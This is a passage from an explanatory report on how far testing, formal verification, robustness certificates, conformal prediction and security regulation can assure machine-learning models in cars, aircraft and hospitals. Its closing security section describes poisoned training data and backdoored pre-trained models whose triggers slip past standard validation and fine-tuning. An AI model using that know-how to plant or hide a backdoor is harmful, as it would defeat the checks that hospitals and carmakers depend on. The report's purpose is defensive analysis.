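The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test cases often come in groups. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 3,000 scans of diseased patients, ten from each of 300 people. If the model misses a tumour in one scan, it will probably miss it in that patient's other scans too. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 scans provide about as much evidence as 545 independent ones. If the model misses none, the test then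 supports an upper limit of one miss in 182 scans, instead of one in 1,000. Driving data have the same problem when cars repeatedly cover the same streets.

A failure rate also depends on where people use the model. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define it as the sum, over all possible inputs the model gets wrong, of how likely each one is in use. Suppose a model misses the disease in one ordinary patient in 10,000, but in one in 50 patients with several other illnesses. If those harder cases make up 1 percent of the total, the overall rate is:

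0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.3 misses per 1,000

If they make up 10 percent at another hospital, the rate is 2.1 per 1,000. The same model is well within the limit at the first hospital but at twice the limit at the second, so even a very large test by the supplier cannot replace a local one.

Rare events can be missing from the data. If one patient in 10,000 has an unusual anatomy, a test of 3,000 patients has a 74 percent chance of including none of them. A model that fails on every such patient could still meet the overall limit, because the group adds only 0.1 misses per 1,000 patients. But a test with no misses would not show that the model is safe for that group. For the same reason, an average over many miles is weak evidence of how a self-driving car will handle a rare but particularly dangerous situation, such as a person trapped under the car.

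Updates are probably the most serious problem for learned models. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software. One example is the update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, which Waymo began replacing less than three months after its release. At the fleet's pace that autumn, driving 275 million miles would have taken more than two and a half years, longer than any single version would have been in use.

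Hospitals face a smaller version of the problem. Michigan had roughly 2,700 sepsis hospitalisations in about 11 months, so it would need about a year to collect enough cases for one test. A hospital with a tenth as many cases would need about ten years, and it may want to refit the model long before then.

Discarding all the old evidence after every update would be too strict, since a small change may leave most of the behaviour as it was. But nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, as Littlewood and Strigini noted. Similarity is especially hard to measure with a retrained network.

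### Simulation and deliberately hard scenarios

Developers can save most of the uneventful miles by testing only dangerous situations. Suppose that a child runs out from between parked cars once in every million miles. If the software gets through 3,000 varied simulations of this without a collision, the rule of three limits its failure rate to one in 1,000 such encounters. The limit per mile is then:

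(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

Road testing would take three billion clean miles to support the same claim. However, the calculation from simulation assumes that the developers know how often children run out, that the simulated children behave like real ones, and that the simulated sensors fail where real sensors would. If children run out ten times more often than the developers think, the limit is ten times too low. The calculation also leaves out every situation that nobody thought to simulate.

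Computers have made long simulated tests much cheaper since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this, but noted that confidence in the results then depends on the simulation and on the method for judging whether each answer is correct. Many simulated miles cannot resolve doubts about either one if the same mistake affects every mile.

A medical model that receives only a few inputs a day could be tested faster than real time, but only with enough different cases whose correct answers are known. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with one input a day could reach even their extreme target in 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. This would require more than 400 million different cases. Developers of diagnostic models usually run out of reliably diagnosed patients long before they run out of computing time.

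### Crashes as a substitute for deaths

Companies prefer to count injuries and crashes rather than deaths because they need fewer miles to compare their fleets with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet could show its reported crash rate is no worse than the human rate by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, while the same test for deaths would take 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven far enough that its lower injury rate is very unlikely to be due to chance.

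Conclusions about deaths, however, require assuming that the software's crashes are no more deadly than those of human drivers. In the 2013 figures, there was one death for every 174 reported crashes. If software cut crashes by 80 percent but each remaining crash were five times as likely to kill, the number of deaths would not change. This could happen if the software were excellent at avoiding minor bumps but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at speed. Waymo's figures show a larger reduction in serious injuries than in injuries overall, which suggests that its remaining crashes are less severe, but this may not hold on freeways or for another company's cars.

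Minor events are also harder to count. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but an estimated total of 382, so including unreported crashes roughly doubles the human benchmark.

### Evidence from before the test

Engineers know more about a system than the number of clean hours it has run. Bayesian methods let them express that knowledge as a probability, called a prior, and update it as results come in. In the simplest version of the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, an observer's prior is equivalent to having already seen *b* hours without a failure. After *t₀* hours of clean testing, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is:

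(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

An observer with no prior knowledge has *b* = 0. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, this observer should expect only a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours. The same test would give a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours only if *b* were already 999,000, in which case almost all of the confidence would come from the prior.

A maker might base such a prior on a development process that has worked before. If the process has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that the next system will also be reliable enough is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 percent. That is encouraging but well short of near certainty, and it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

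The method can help more if there is a good chance the software has no faults. Suppose an engineer thinks a small program is 90 percent likely to be perfect, and otherwise fails once in 1,000 hours. After 3,000 clean hours, the chance that it is perfect rises to over 99 percent. But if a faulty version would fail only once in a million hours, the same test leaves the chance at about 90 percent. Bensalem and colleagues consider a perfect model unlikely in any real application of machine learning, because failures are so easy to find.

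Bayesian methods are still useful because they force people to state their assumptions. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect that expert judgement will always play a part and look for ways to make claims based on it more cautious. The danger is that a confident expert at the company that built the model supplies a strong prior, which a short test then appears to confirm.

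### Evidence from gradual deployment

Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. A company might start with a few cars in one city, and add more only if those cars have a good safety record. This shows what mistakes the cars make in real traffic, so it avoids much of the doubt about simulation.

A gradual introduction assumes that the early conditions resemble the later ones, that the company notices its failures, and that updates do not undo what it has learned. Staff may not notice when a sepsis score wrongly stays low, so a hospital will learn little about missed cases unless it checks the outcomes of patients who got no alert.

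Gradual deployment alone cannot make the early stages safe. If a company's only evidence were its failure-free mileage, and it doubled its total mileage at each stage, the even-odds rule would imply a 50 percent chance of a failure in each stage. That risk may be acceptable when a failure means a dented bumper, but not when it means a death. The company therefore needs good evidence from other sources before it starts. Strigini argues that confidence after a period of safe operation still depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand.

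Someone has to bear the remaining risk while the evidence accumulates. Supporters of early deployment argue that it could save more lives later if the software improves faster through use. Strigini describes this as a transfer of risk between present and future users, and asks whether it is ethical. The transfer is harder to justify for pedestrians, who share the road with the first cars whether or not they agreed to take part.

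## What do academic safety methods guarantee, and how far is that from what a critical system needs?

Testing cannot show that a model fails less than once in a billion hours, so many researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees. A program can now prove in under two minutes that a small collision-avoidance network obeys a given rule for every input in a stated range. Other methods give guarantees about noisy images, or about how often a set of predictions contains the right answer. But none of these guarantees shows that the risk from a hazard is tolerable. Most concern a single model, and cover either small changes to an input or an average over familiar data.

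### Proving a rule for every input

Formal verification checks a whole range of inputs at once, rather than one at a time as a test does. An engineer states a range for each input and a condition on the output. For example, a collision-avoidance network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is close and straight ahead. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the range or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. The verifier may run out of time before doing either.

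Verifying a deep network is difficult because a typical unit behaves in one of two ways, depending on whether its total input is positive or negative, so each extra unit can double the number of cases to check. Mohseni and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Verifiers avoid most of the cases by calculating limits on what each unit can produce. Suppose that an input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and that a tiny network calculates:

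u = max(0, x)

v = max(0, −x)

y = u + v

The engineer wants a proof that *y* never exceeds 1. Taken separately, *u* and *v* can each reach 1, so the verifier's first limit on *y* is 2, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the range of *x* at 0. If *x* is positive, *v* is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *u* is 0 and *y* is also at most 1, which completes the proof. The best verifiers use tighter limits, so they need fewer splits, and they work on many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

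The best-known early proofs concern the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. Some proofs took days, and some never finished. Researchers still use the same properties as a benchmark, which has 186 queries (4 × 45 + 6) because four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each.

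Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The verifiers proved that the networks followed the rule in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

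A network can break a rule without causing a collision, since the drone may still turn in time. But the simulated encounters in which such networks matched the official tables did not produce a list of the situations in which a rule fails. Finding those situations is probably the most useful thing a verifier does for an engineer.

### Larger networks and wrong answers

Thirteen tools competed on 30 sets of problems in the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition, or 94 percent. It proved that the rule held in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

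The 94 percent is not a success rate for real systems. Researchers proposed the problems, and the participating teams voted on which ones to include in the main part. Nearly a third of the queries concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. On networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that sort small photographs into 100 classes, the winner settled 80 percent of the queries. The 80 percent is too low as a general estimate, because the proposers had removed the easiest images.

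Perception for cars is much further from what a critical system needs. The competition's object detector replaces the main part of the original network with a much smaller one, and its images measure 52 by 52 pixels, while a car's camera can produce images with millions of pixels. The detector also passes if at least one of its predicted boxes still identifies the object, even though that box may not be accurate enough for the car to brake in time.

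Verification already works well on some models with fewer inputs. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied networks that estimate how much working life a component has left. Seven tools settled all 62 queries about these networks, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Some queries tested whether the estimate stays within a set limit of change when sensor readings vary by 5 to 40 percent. Others tested whether the estimate falls within an expected range when the readings are within given ranges. An engineer could plausibly write such rules as safety requirements, because each input is a physical measurement.

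A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. The organisers counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers from Agate, an unfinished tool, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The winner had one and Vibecheck, in second place, had none, although Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI system wrote much of the code.

An assessor would therefore want evidence about the verifier as well as the network. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that can be checked independently. Even then, rounding would remain a problem, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic while computers round their results. In borderline cases, the same network can satisfy a rule on one computer and break it on another. The organisers handled this by checking every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. An aircraft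 maker would have to show that the proof still holds for the code on its own flight computer.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also make proofs easier by changing how they train a network. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each image, while certified training reduces an upper limit on the worst error that any small change to the image could cause. A network has certified robustness on an image if there is a proof that its answer stays the same for every change up to a stated size. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists.

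Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained with recent methods. Four of them classify photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes. An allowed change of 2/255 means that every colour value may shift by up to two of the 255 brightness steps, which people would hardly notice. The best certified accuracy at this size was 66.0 percent, from a network with an ordinary accuracy of 83.5 percent. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy was 35.5 percent, from a network with an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 percent.

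Networks without certified training classify well over 95 percent of these photographs correctly, so certified training greatly reduces accuracy. A pedestrian detector that misclassified 43 percent of ordinary images would be far more dangerous than an accurate one without a certificate. Researchers may reduce this loss of accuracy, but for now a developer who wants certificates for larger changes has to accept more errors on unchanged images.

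Some proofs also take too long to finish. A wider version of the 2/255 network had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4 percent, but a certified accuracy of only 60.3 percent. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on 14.3 percent of the images, so the true figure could be between 60.3 and 74.6 percent.

Certified accuracy is measured on test images, so a car that relied on certificates would need a new one for every camera image, within a fraction of a second. Each certificate would show only that small changes to the image do not alter the model's answer, which could still be wrong.

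### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks, because it only needs their answers. For one image, the method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy.
2. Run the network on all the copies.
3. Return the class that the network chose most often.
4. Use the counts to calculate a lower limit, *p*, on the probability that the network chooses this class under such noise.

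Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the majority answer cannot change if the total change to the image is smaller than a radius R:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ comes from the normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is:

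R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

This is a very small change. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. If the change affects all values equally, each can shift by 0.64 / √150,528, or about 0.00165, which is less than half of one brightness step. Changes that occur in normal use are much larger:

- Light fog that shifts every value by 0.05 makes a total change of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19, which is 30 times the radius.
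- Glare that turns a grey patch of 50 by 50 pixels white makes a total change of 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 68 times the radius.
- A new scanner that makes every pixel in a greyscale scan of 512 by 512 pixels brighter by 0.01 makes a total change of 0.01 × 512, or about 5, which is eight times the radius.

The network may still give the right answer in all three cases, but the certificate is not evidence that it will. Developers can increase the radius by adding more noise, but the noise also hides details the network needs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified a correct answer at a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of test photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection.

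More copies increase the radius only a little. If the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the lower limit on *p* at 99.9 percent confidence is about 0.99993, and the radius is still only 1.9. This requires running the network 100,000 times for a single image. A confidence of 99.9 percent also allows up to one wrong certificate in 1,000, which is a lot for a system that is allowed to fail only once in a hundred million hours.

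### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have tried to detect inputs that differ from the training data, such as a snowy road when all the training images show summer. A detector gives each input a score, and developers choose a threshold that lets most familiar inputs through. The system can hand the rejected inputs to a person or a simpler program.

The simplest score is the model's own confidence in its answer. Mohseni and colleagues warn that a deep network's probabilities do not fully represent its uncertainty, so using them does not guarantee that a failure will be noticed. A network can assign a high probability to one of its classes even when the object belongs to none of them, because it has to divide the probability between the classes it has.

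Bensalem and colleagues outline a more elaborate detector. It records the features the network calculates for known examples, groups similar examples, and encloses each group in a box. The detector accepts a new input that falls in a box of examples the network got right, rejects one that falls in a box of its mistakes, and treats one outside every box as unfamiliar.

The known examples in a box also limit the network's likely error rate there. One standard tool for this is Hoeffding's inequality. For *m* independent examples and a chance δ of being wrong, the true error rate exceeds the observed rate by less than:

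√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. Even if the network got all 1,000 right, testers could claim only that its error rate in this box is below 3.9 percent. The rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.3 percent because it is specific to tests without failures. Both limits assume that future inputs in the box resemble the examples.

No comparable calculation covers unfamiliar inputs in general, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a system might encounter. Developers can measure how many snowy images a detector rejects, but that does not show how it would respond to a flood. They could set a very strict threshold, but a detector that rejected every input would be useless, even though it would make no dangerous mistakes. Even a moderate threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour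 on a camera that takes ten images a second.

A familiar input can also lead to a dangerous decision. Waymo's cars recognised the school buses they illegally passed, so a detector of unfamiliar images would probably not have helped.

### Conformal prediction

A model normally gives one answer. Conformal prediction turns this into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For 95 percent, the usual version works as follows:

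1. Set aside *n* labelled examples that the model has not seen in training.
2. For each example, calculate how badly the true label fits the model's output, for instance as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
3. Sort these scores from low to high and take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score is no higher than this one.

Conformal prediction gives each new case a set of possible labels, keeping those whose error scores fall within a limit calculated from labelled examples. With 999 examples, the limit for 95 percent coverage is the 950th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same population as the examples, its set contains the true label with a probability of at least 95 percent. This holds for any model, though a bad model produces larger sets. The method takes little computation, and a hospital can apply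 it to a customised model using its own records. If a patient's set contains both "sepsis" and "no sepsis", staff know that the prediction is inconclusive.

The 95 percent is an average over all cases. Suppose that the sets contain the right answer for 99 percent of ordinary patients, but for only 59 percent of patients with several other illnesses, who make up a tenth of the total. The overall rate is:

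0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95

The guarantee holds even though the method fails for 41 percent of the patients who may need it most. A hospital can calibrate each group separately, but it has to identify the groups in advance and have enough examples from each.

A 95 percent guarantee also allows one error in 20. If an engineer wants at most one error in a million, the position in step 3 exceeds *n* unless there are at least 999,999 labelled examples. With fewer examples, the set must include every possible label, so it is always right but gives no information. A hospital with 3,000 examples can get a useful guarantee of no better than about one error in 3,000. The guarantee also lapses when the population changes, for example after the hospital buys a new scanner.

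### The methods side by side

| Method | What is proved | Size of system shown | What a safety assessor would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A stated rule holds for every input in a stated range | All 186 queries on ACAS Xu networks of about 13,000 parameters; 80% of queries on image classifiers of up to 3.8 million | Evidence that the rules cover the hazards, and that the verifier and the final code are correct |
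| Training for certified robustness | No change within a stated size alters the answer for a particular image | 66% of CIFAR-10 test images, at two brightness steps | High accuracy on unchanged images, and proofs for fog, glare or a new scanner |
| Randomised smoothing | No total change below R alters the answer, with a stated confidence | 49% of ImageNet test images, at a radius of 0.5 | Proofs for larger changes, and answers fast enough for a moving car |
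| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | At most, limits on false alarms or errors for data like the known examples | Any network whose outputs or internal features developers can record | A limit on how many dangerous inputs get through |
| Conformal prediction | The set contains the right answer at a chosen average rate | Any model, given enough labelled examples | Guarantees for each group of patients, for changed conditions and for very rare errors |

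### A small change to an image is not a hazard

A safety engineer starts from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and asks what could cause it, like rain on the lens or a pedestrian behind a van. Most robustness proofs cover changes to a given image in which each pixel's brightness shifts by no more than a set number of steps. No accepted method converts the causes of a hazard into these pixel limits, or the reverse, so even many robustness proofs may not reduce the estimated risk of hitting a pedestrian at all.

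Researchers have tried to verify how models behave under physical changes instead. One problem set in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that moves slightly in a room. The best tools proved in 93 of 100 cases that the classifier's answer stayed the same. But the proposers' example movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, and vibration alone could move a camera on a car further than that.

In another approach, which comes closer to real hazards, researchers train a second network, a generator, to produce camera images from a few numbers, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. A verifier can then check whether the first network's distance estimate stays close to the true distance over a range of distances and surroundings. The best tools settled 20 of 21 such queries, proving eight and finding counterexamples to 12. In a similar set of 60 queries about an aircraft that steers along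 a taxiway by camera, most of the tools that attempted the set proved 59.

These rules concern distance and position, which matter for safety, rather than pixels. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If its training data contained no images taken through a wet lens, the proofs do not cover such images. Showing that generated images resemble real ones also takes the kind of testing that the proofs were supposed to replace.

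Even a complete proof can be about the wrong rule. Mohseni and colleagues note that shallow and linear models with few inputs are much easier to verify than image networks. An engineer could have proved, for instance, that no single measurement can change the first Epic sepsis score by more than a certain amount, but this would not have made the score better at detecting sepsis.

Test data can also differ greatly from the conditions of use. Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained on German road signs classified 96.5 percent of German test images correctly, but only 88.2 percent of Belgian and 81.5 percent of Chinese ones, even though they had removed signs with no German equivalent. The error rate was about five times as high on the Chinese images as on the German ones. Certificates calculated for German images would be weak evidence of safety for a car maker that sells in China.

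### A component is not a system

Mohseni and colleagues use "dependability" for how well a single component performs, and "safety" for a property of the whole system. They observe that machine learning papers often use "safety" loosely to mean a model's resistance to adversarial examples. A model can resist these and still be part of a dangerous system, for example if the brakes react too late to its output.

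Combining guarantees for several components is difficult because their failures, like those of separately written programs, are often related. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million times. Now suppose that both fail only in heavy rain, which falls 1 percent of the time, and that each then misses one pedestrian in ten. Each still has an overall rate of one in 1,000. But even if their failures are independent during rain, the rate at which both fail is:

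0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

That is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse, even though the figures for the separate components have not changed. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that an average error rate for the perception model is enough only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, engineers need a guarantee for the particular input the system is processing.

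Some proofs do cover a whole control system, including how it moves. In one part of the 2026 competition, verifiers checked whether controllers keep a system within safe limits from every starting point in a bounded range. The best tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six, but the systems had only two to six variables, such as a position or a speed. In another set, about a simplified flying drone, two tools proved 68 of 80 queries and found counterexamples for the rest. That set uses a small network to approximate the drone's equations of motion, so the proofs apply to the real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

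Nothing similar is possible yet for a sepsis alert, because no equations describe how a tired nurse responds to repeated false alarms during a shift. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a process for arguing that a learned component is safe. Under AMLAS, such an argument is meaningful only in the context of the wider system and its surroundings.

### What the literature reviews found

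In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) suspected that researchers put much more effort into applying machine learning in critical systems than into checking whether the result was safe. They searched 16 journals and conferences from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant papers. Of these, 38 applied machine learning in critical systems, 36 examined the safety of learned components, and 74 used machine learning to analyse safety, for example by searching accident records. Some papers belonged to more than one group.

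The team was surprised that the two numbers, 38 and 36, were so close. It suspected that many papers on applications do not mention safety in their titles, so it also searched two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport for machine learning papers of any kind. One conference had published no papers on the safety of learned components in six years, and the other only a couple, while both had published many on applications.

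The comparison is not entirely fair, because the looser search was bound to find more applications. But it should also have found more safety papers, so the difference in searches doesn't easily explain why there were almost none. The survey is reasonable evidence of a gap in research on vehicles, and it weakens the claim that researchers in general ignored safety. Counting papers also shows only how much attention the methods received, not whether they work.

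Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from January 2015 to September 2020 on methods that could help to certify learned systems, mainly in transport. They sorted the papers into six topics: robustness, uncertainty, explanation, verification, safe trial-and-error learning, and direct proposals for certification. Researchers mostly studied these topics separately and used a narrow range of datasets and models. Tambon and colleagues also called for closer links between universities and industry.

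This separation matters because an assessor needs the robustness proof, the uncertainty estimate and the explanation to cover the same network. If each covers a different network, the assessor does not have enough evidence about any of them.

Both counts stop in 2020, and research has grown since then, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still describes a mismatch between how developers build learned models and how aviation standards expect them to work. It cites a systematic review which found that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality, and that verification, monitoring and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives. Developers have shown that conventional aviation assurance can work up to level C for a few applications, such as recognising runway signs. Level C is one level above the low-criticality networks of Dmitriev and colleagues,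 but two levels below software whose failure could be catastrophic.

### What the researchers reply

Many researchers in this field agree that their methods do not yet give the guarantees that critical systems need. Bensalem and colleagues say so directly. They consider a deterministic guarantee, meaning proof that no failure can occur, infeasible in practice because nobody can fully describe the surroundings in which the system will work. They also see no practical way to get tight limits on the exact probability of failure. They propose a weaker, statistical guarantee:

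P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

We can be more than 1 − δ confident that the model's error rate in use is at most ε. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, about 3,000 representative test cases can support this claim if the model makes no errors on them. The claim has the advantage of covering errors in use rather than small changes to an image.

Engineers could pair the model with a monitor that rejects doubtful inputs, and then calculate how the remaining errors affect the whole system. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 inputs and the monitor rejects 99 percent of those errors, the system acts on one wrong output in 100,000 inputs. The monitor would not need to interpret the scene as well as the model does. But engineers would have to show that the 99 percent also holds for rare situations, and for a target of one failure in a billion hours, this would again take more data than they could collect.

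The proposal is also unfinished, because Bensalem and colleagues describe one limit on errors inside the monitor's boxes and another on how often future inputs fall inside them, but leave combining the two limits to later work.

Engineers can still use the existing methods to find faults. Bensalem and colleagues recommend searching for failures first, and starting a formal proof only once the search finds no more. This approach could already give an assessor strong evidence that specific rules hold for a maintenance model with a few hundred sensor readings. But engineers cannot yet write down the rule they would want to prove for a camera that has to recognise any pedestrian in any weather.

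## What security do critical systems require, and do machine learning models meet it?

Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices already have to defend their products against attackers. They must work out how someone could attack a product, protect its updates, know what software it contains, fix weaknesses and respond to incidents. They can partly extend these measures to a learned model, because it is a file that they can sign, encrypt and replace like any other. But many of a model's weaknesses come from its training, and engineers can't find and correct those line by line as they can with errors in ordinary code.

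### What the rules require

For software that brakes a car, a typical set of security requirements looks like this:

1. **Threat analysis.** Engineers list the possible attacks, such as false messages on the car's internal network. They rate each one by the harm it could do and by how feasible it is, which depends on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need.
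2. **Protected updates.** The maker signs each new version with a secret key, and the car refuses software without a valid signature.
3. **Component inventory.** The maker lists every piece of software in the car, including suppliers' parts. If someone finds a flaw in a shared part, the list shows which cars have it.
4. **Vulnerability handling.** The maker assesses reported weaknesses and releases fixes.
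5. **Incident response.** The maker watches for attacks, keeps logs, contains the damage and restores normal service.

For cars, the main rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which applies in the EU, Britain and some other countries but not in the United States, where Waymo and Tesla run their driverless fleets. Before an authority approves a vehicle type, the maker must assess its risks, including those from suppliers. The authority checks the documents and tests sample vehicles. The maker also needs a certificate for its security management, valid for up to three years, and must report on its monitoring at least once a year. The current text dates from January 2025. A clarification of its scope goes to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that a separate regulation,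 No. 156, covers software updates.

The engineering detail is in ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO, 2021), whose first edition is still current. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on a second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. He was also still looking for volunteers to write guidance on component inventories for the car supply chain.

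Aviation's best-known security standards, DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe, are out of date. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), known as ED-202B, replaced ED-202A in October 2024, and DO-326B is its US counterpart. The main improvements concern how manufacturers assess the effect of an aircraft change on security. *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) lists the companion documents on methods, ED-203A and DO-356A. In Europe, a 2020 certification rule, CS-25.1319, requires aircraft makers and their suppliers to identify, assess and reduce security threats, according to *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (2024).

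These aviation documents concern "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction" with an aircraft. It is unclear whether that includes a pattern someone painted beside a runway to mislead a landing camera.

The FDA's current guidance for medical devices, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), replaced a version from June 2025 and is not binding. Section 524B of the US law on medical devices is binding. Since March 2023, it has required makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to include security information when they apply to sell them. According to Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, this information includes an inventory of software components and a plan for vulnerabilities that appear after release.

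The FDA explicitly applies its security objectives to devices that contain AI. One objective is that makers can patch a device securely and quickly. These requirements generally do not apply to a model that a hospital builds for its own use.

### What learned models add

Four kinds of attack are specific to learned models or work differently against them:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example | Why ordinary security is not enough |
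|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Changes what the model receives | Stickers on a stop sign | The attacker never touches the car or its network |
| Poisoned training data | Changes the examples the model learns from | False labels in hospital records | A valid signature on the finished model does not reveal bad data |
| Tampered pre-trained model | Changes a model that others download and adapt | An image model that misreads any sign with a certain mark | Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the mark |
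| Model theft | Copies the file, or imitates the model after sending it many queries | A rival copy of a diagnostic model | Each query can look like normal use |

The UN car regulation has a long list of threats that carmakers must consider, such as fake updates and falsified brake settings, but no entry is specific to learned models. The closest entry to putting a sticker on a stop sign to fool a model is manipulating the information that a sensor collects, for example by placing a magnet next to a gearbox sensor. As a countermeasure, the regulation prescribes preventing and detecting unauthorised access, which does not help if the attacker changes only the sign.

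Elsewhere in the list, UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources, which is more useful because a car's map may show that there should be a stop sign. Makers must also consider any other relevant risk, so the regulation does not exempt them from analysing attacks on models, but they have to identify these attacks themselves.

Poisoned data are hard to find by inspection. Mass General Brigham trained its sepsis score on about 250,000 hospital visits. Suppose that someone had altered 50 of those records, and that a reviewer checked 1,000 at random. The chance of seeing no altered record would be:

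(1 − 50/250,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 percent

Whether 50 records would be enough to change the model's behaviour depends on the model and the alteration. Testing would probably reveal a general drop in accuracy, but it might miss a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, that a model with a backdoor can pass standard validation if the test data do not contain the trigger.

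The rule of three does not solve this problem, because a model can get 3,000 ordinary cases right and still fail every time the trigger is present. The attacker decides how often the trigger appears.

Model theft is mainly a commercial problem, but it can also weaken safety. Someone with a copy of a model can search for inputs that cause errors, and the owner's logs will not record the search.

### What a customised model inherits

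An organisation that fine-tunes a model has usually never seen the data the original was trained on. If none of its own examples contains a backdoor's trigger, fine-tuning does not specifically train the model to lose the backdoor. The organisation's tests will probably miss the backdoor because they lack the trigger too, and recalibration would not remove it.

Training from scratch avoids an inherited model, but the organisation then has to protect its own records, labels and training software. Each refit with new data also gives an attacker another opportunity. One security advantage of customising is that poisoned records at one hospital affect only that hospital's model, but a fault in a shared base model can affect everyone who adapted it.

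A component inventory should help here, and researchers have proposed one for AI that lists base models and datasets as well as code. Thapa and colleagues report that the tools for producing such inventories are still immature, and that an inventory or signature can establish where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it, but cannot prove that it behaves safely.

The information for an inventory may not exist either. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the published models had a model card, the usual summary of what a model is for and how its developers trained it. Fewer than 20 percent of the cards had a completed section on risks, limitations and biases. A hospital or car maker that downloads a model cannot list the training data if the developer never described it.

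### Why patching a model is harder than patching code

If braking software accepts a false message, a programmer can add a check and confirm that the car now rejects it. Developers whose network misreads an altered sign would normally retrain it with examples of such signs, and then have to repeat much of their safety testing.

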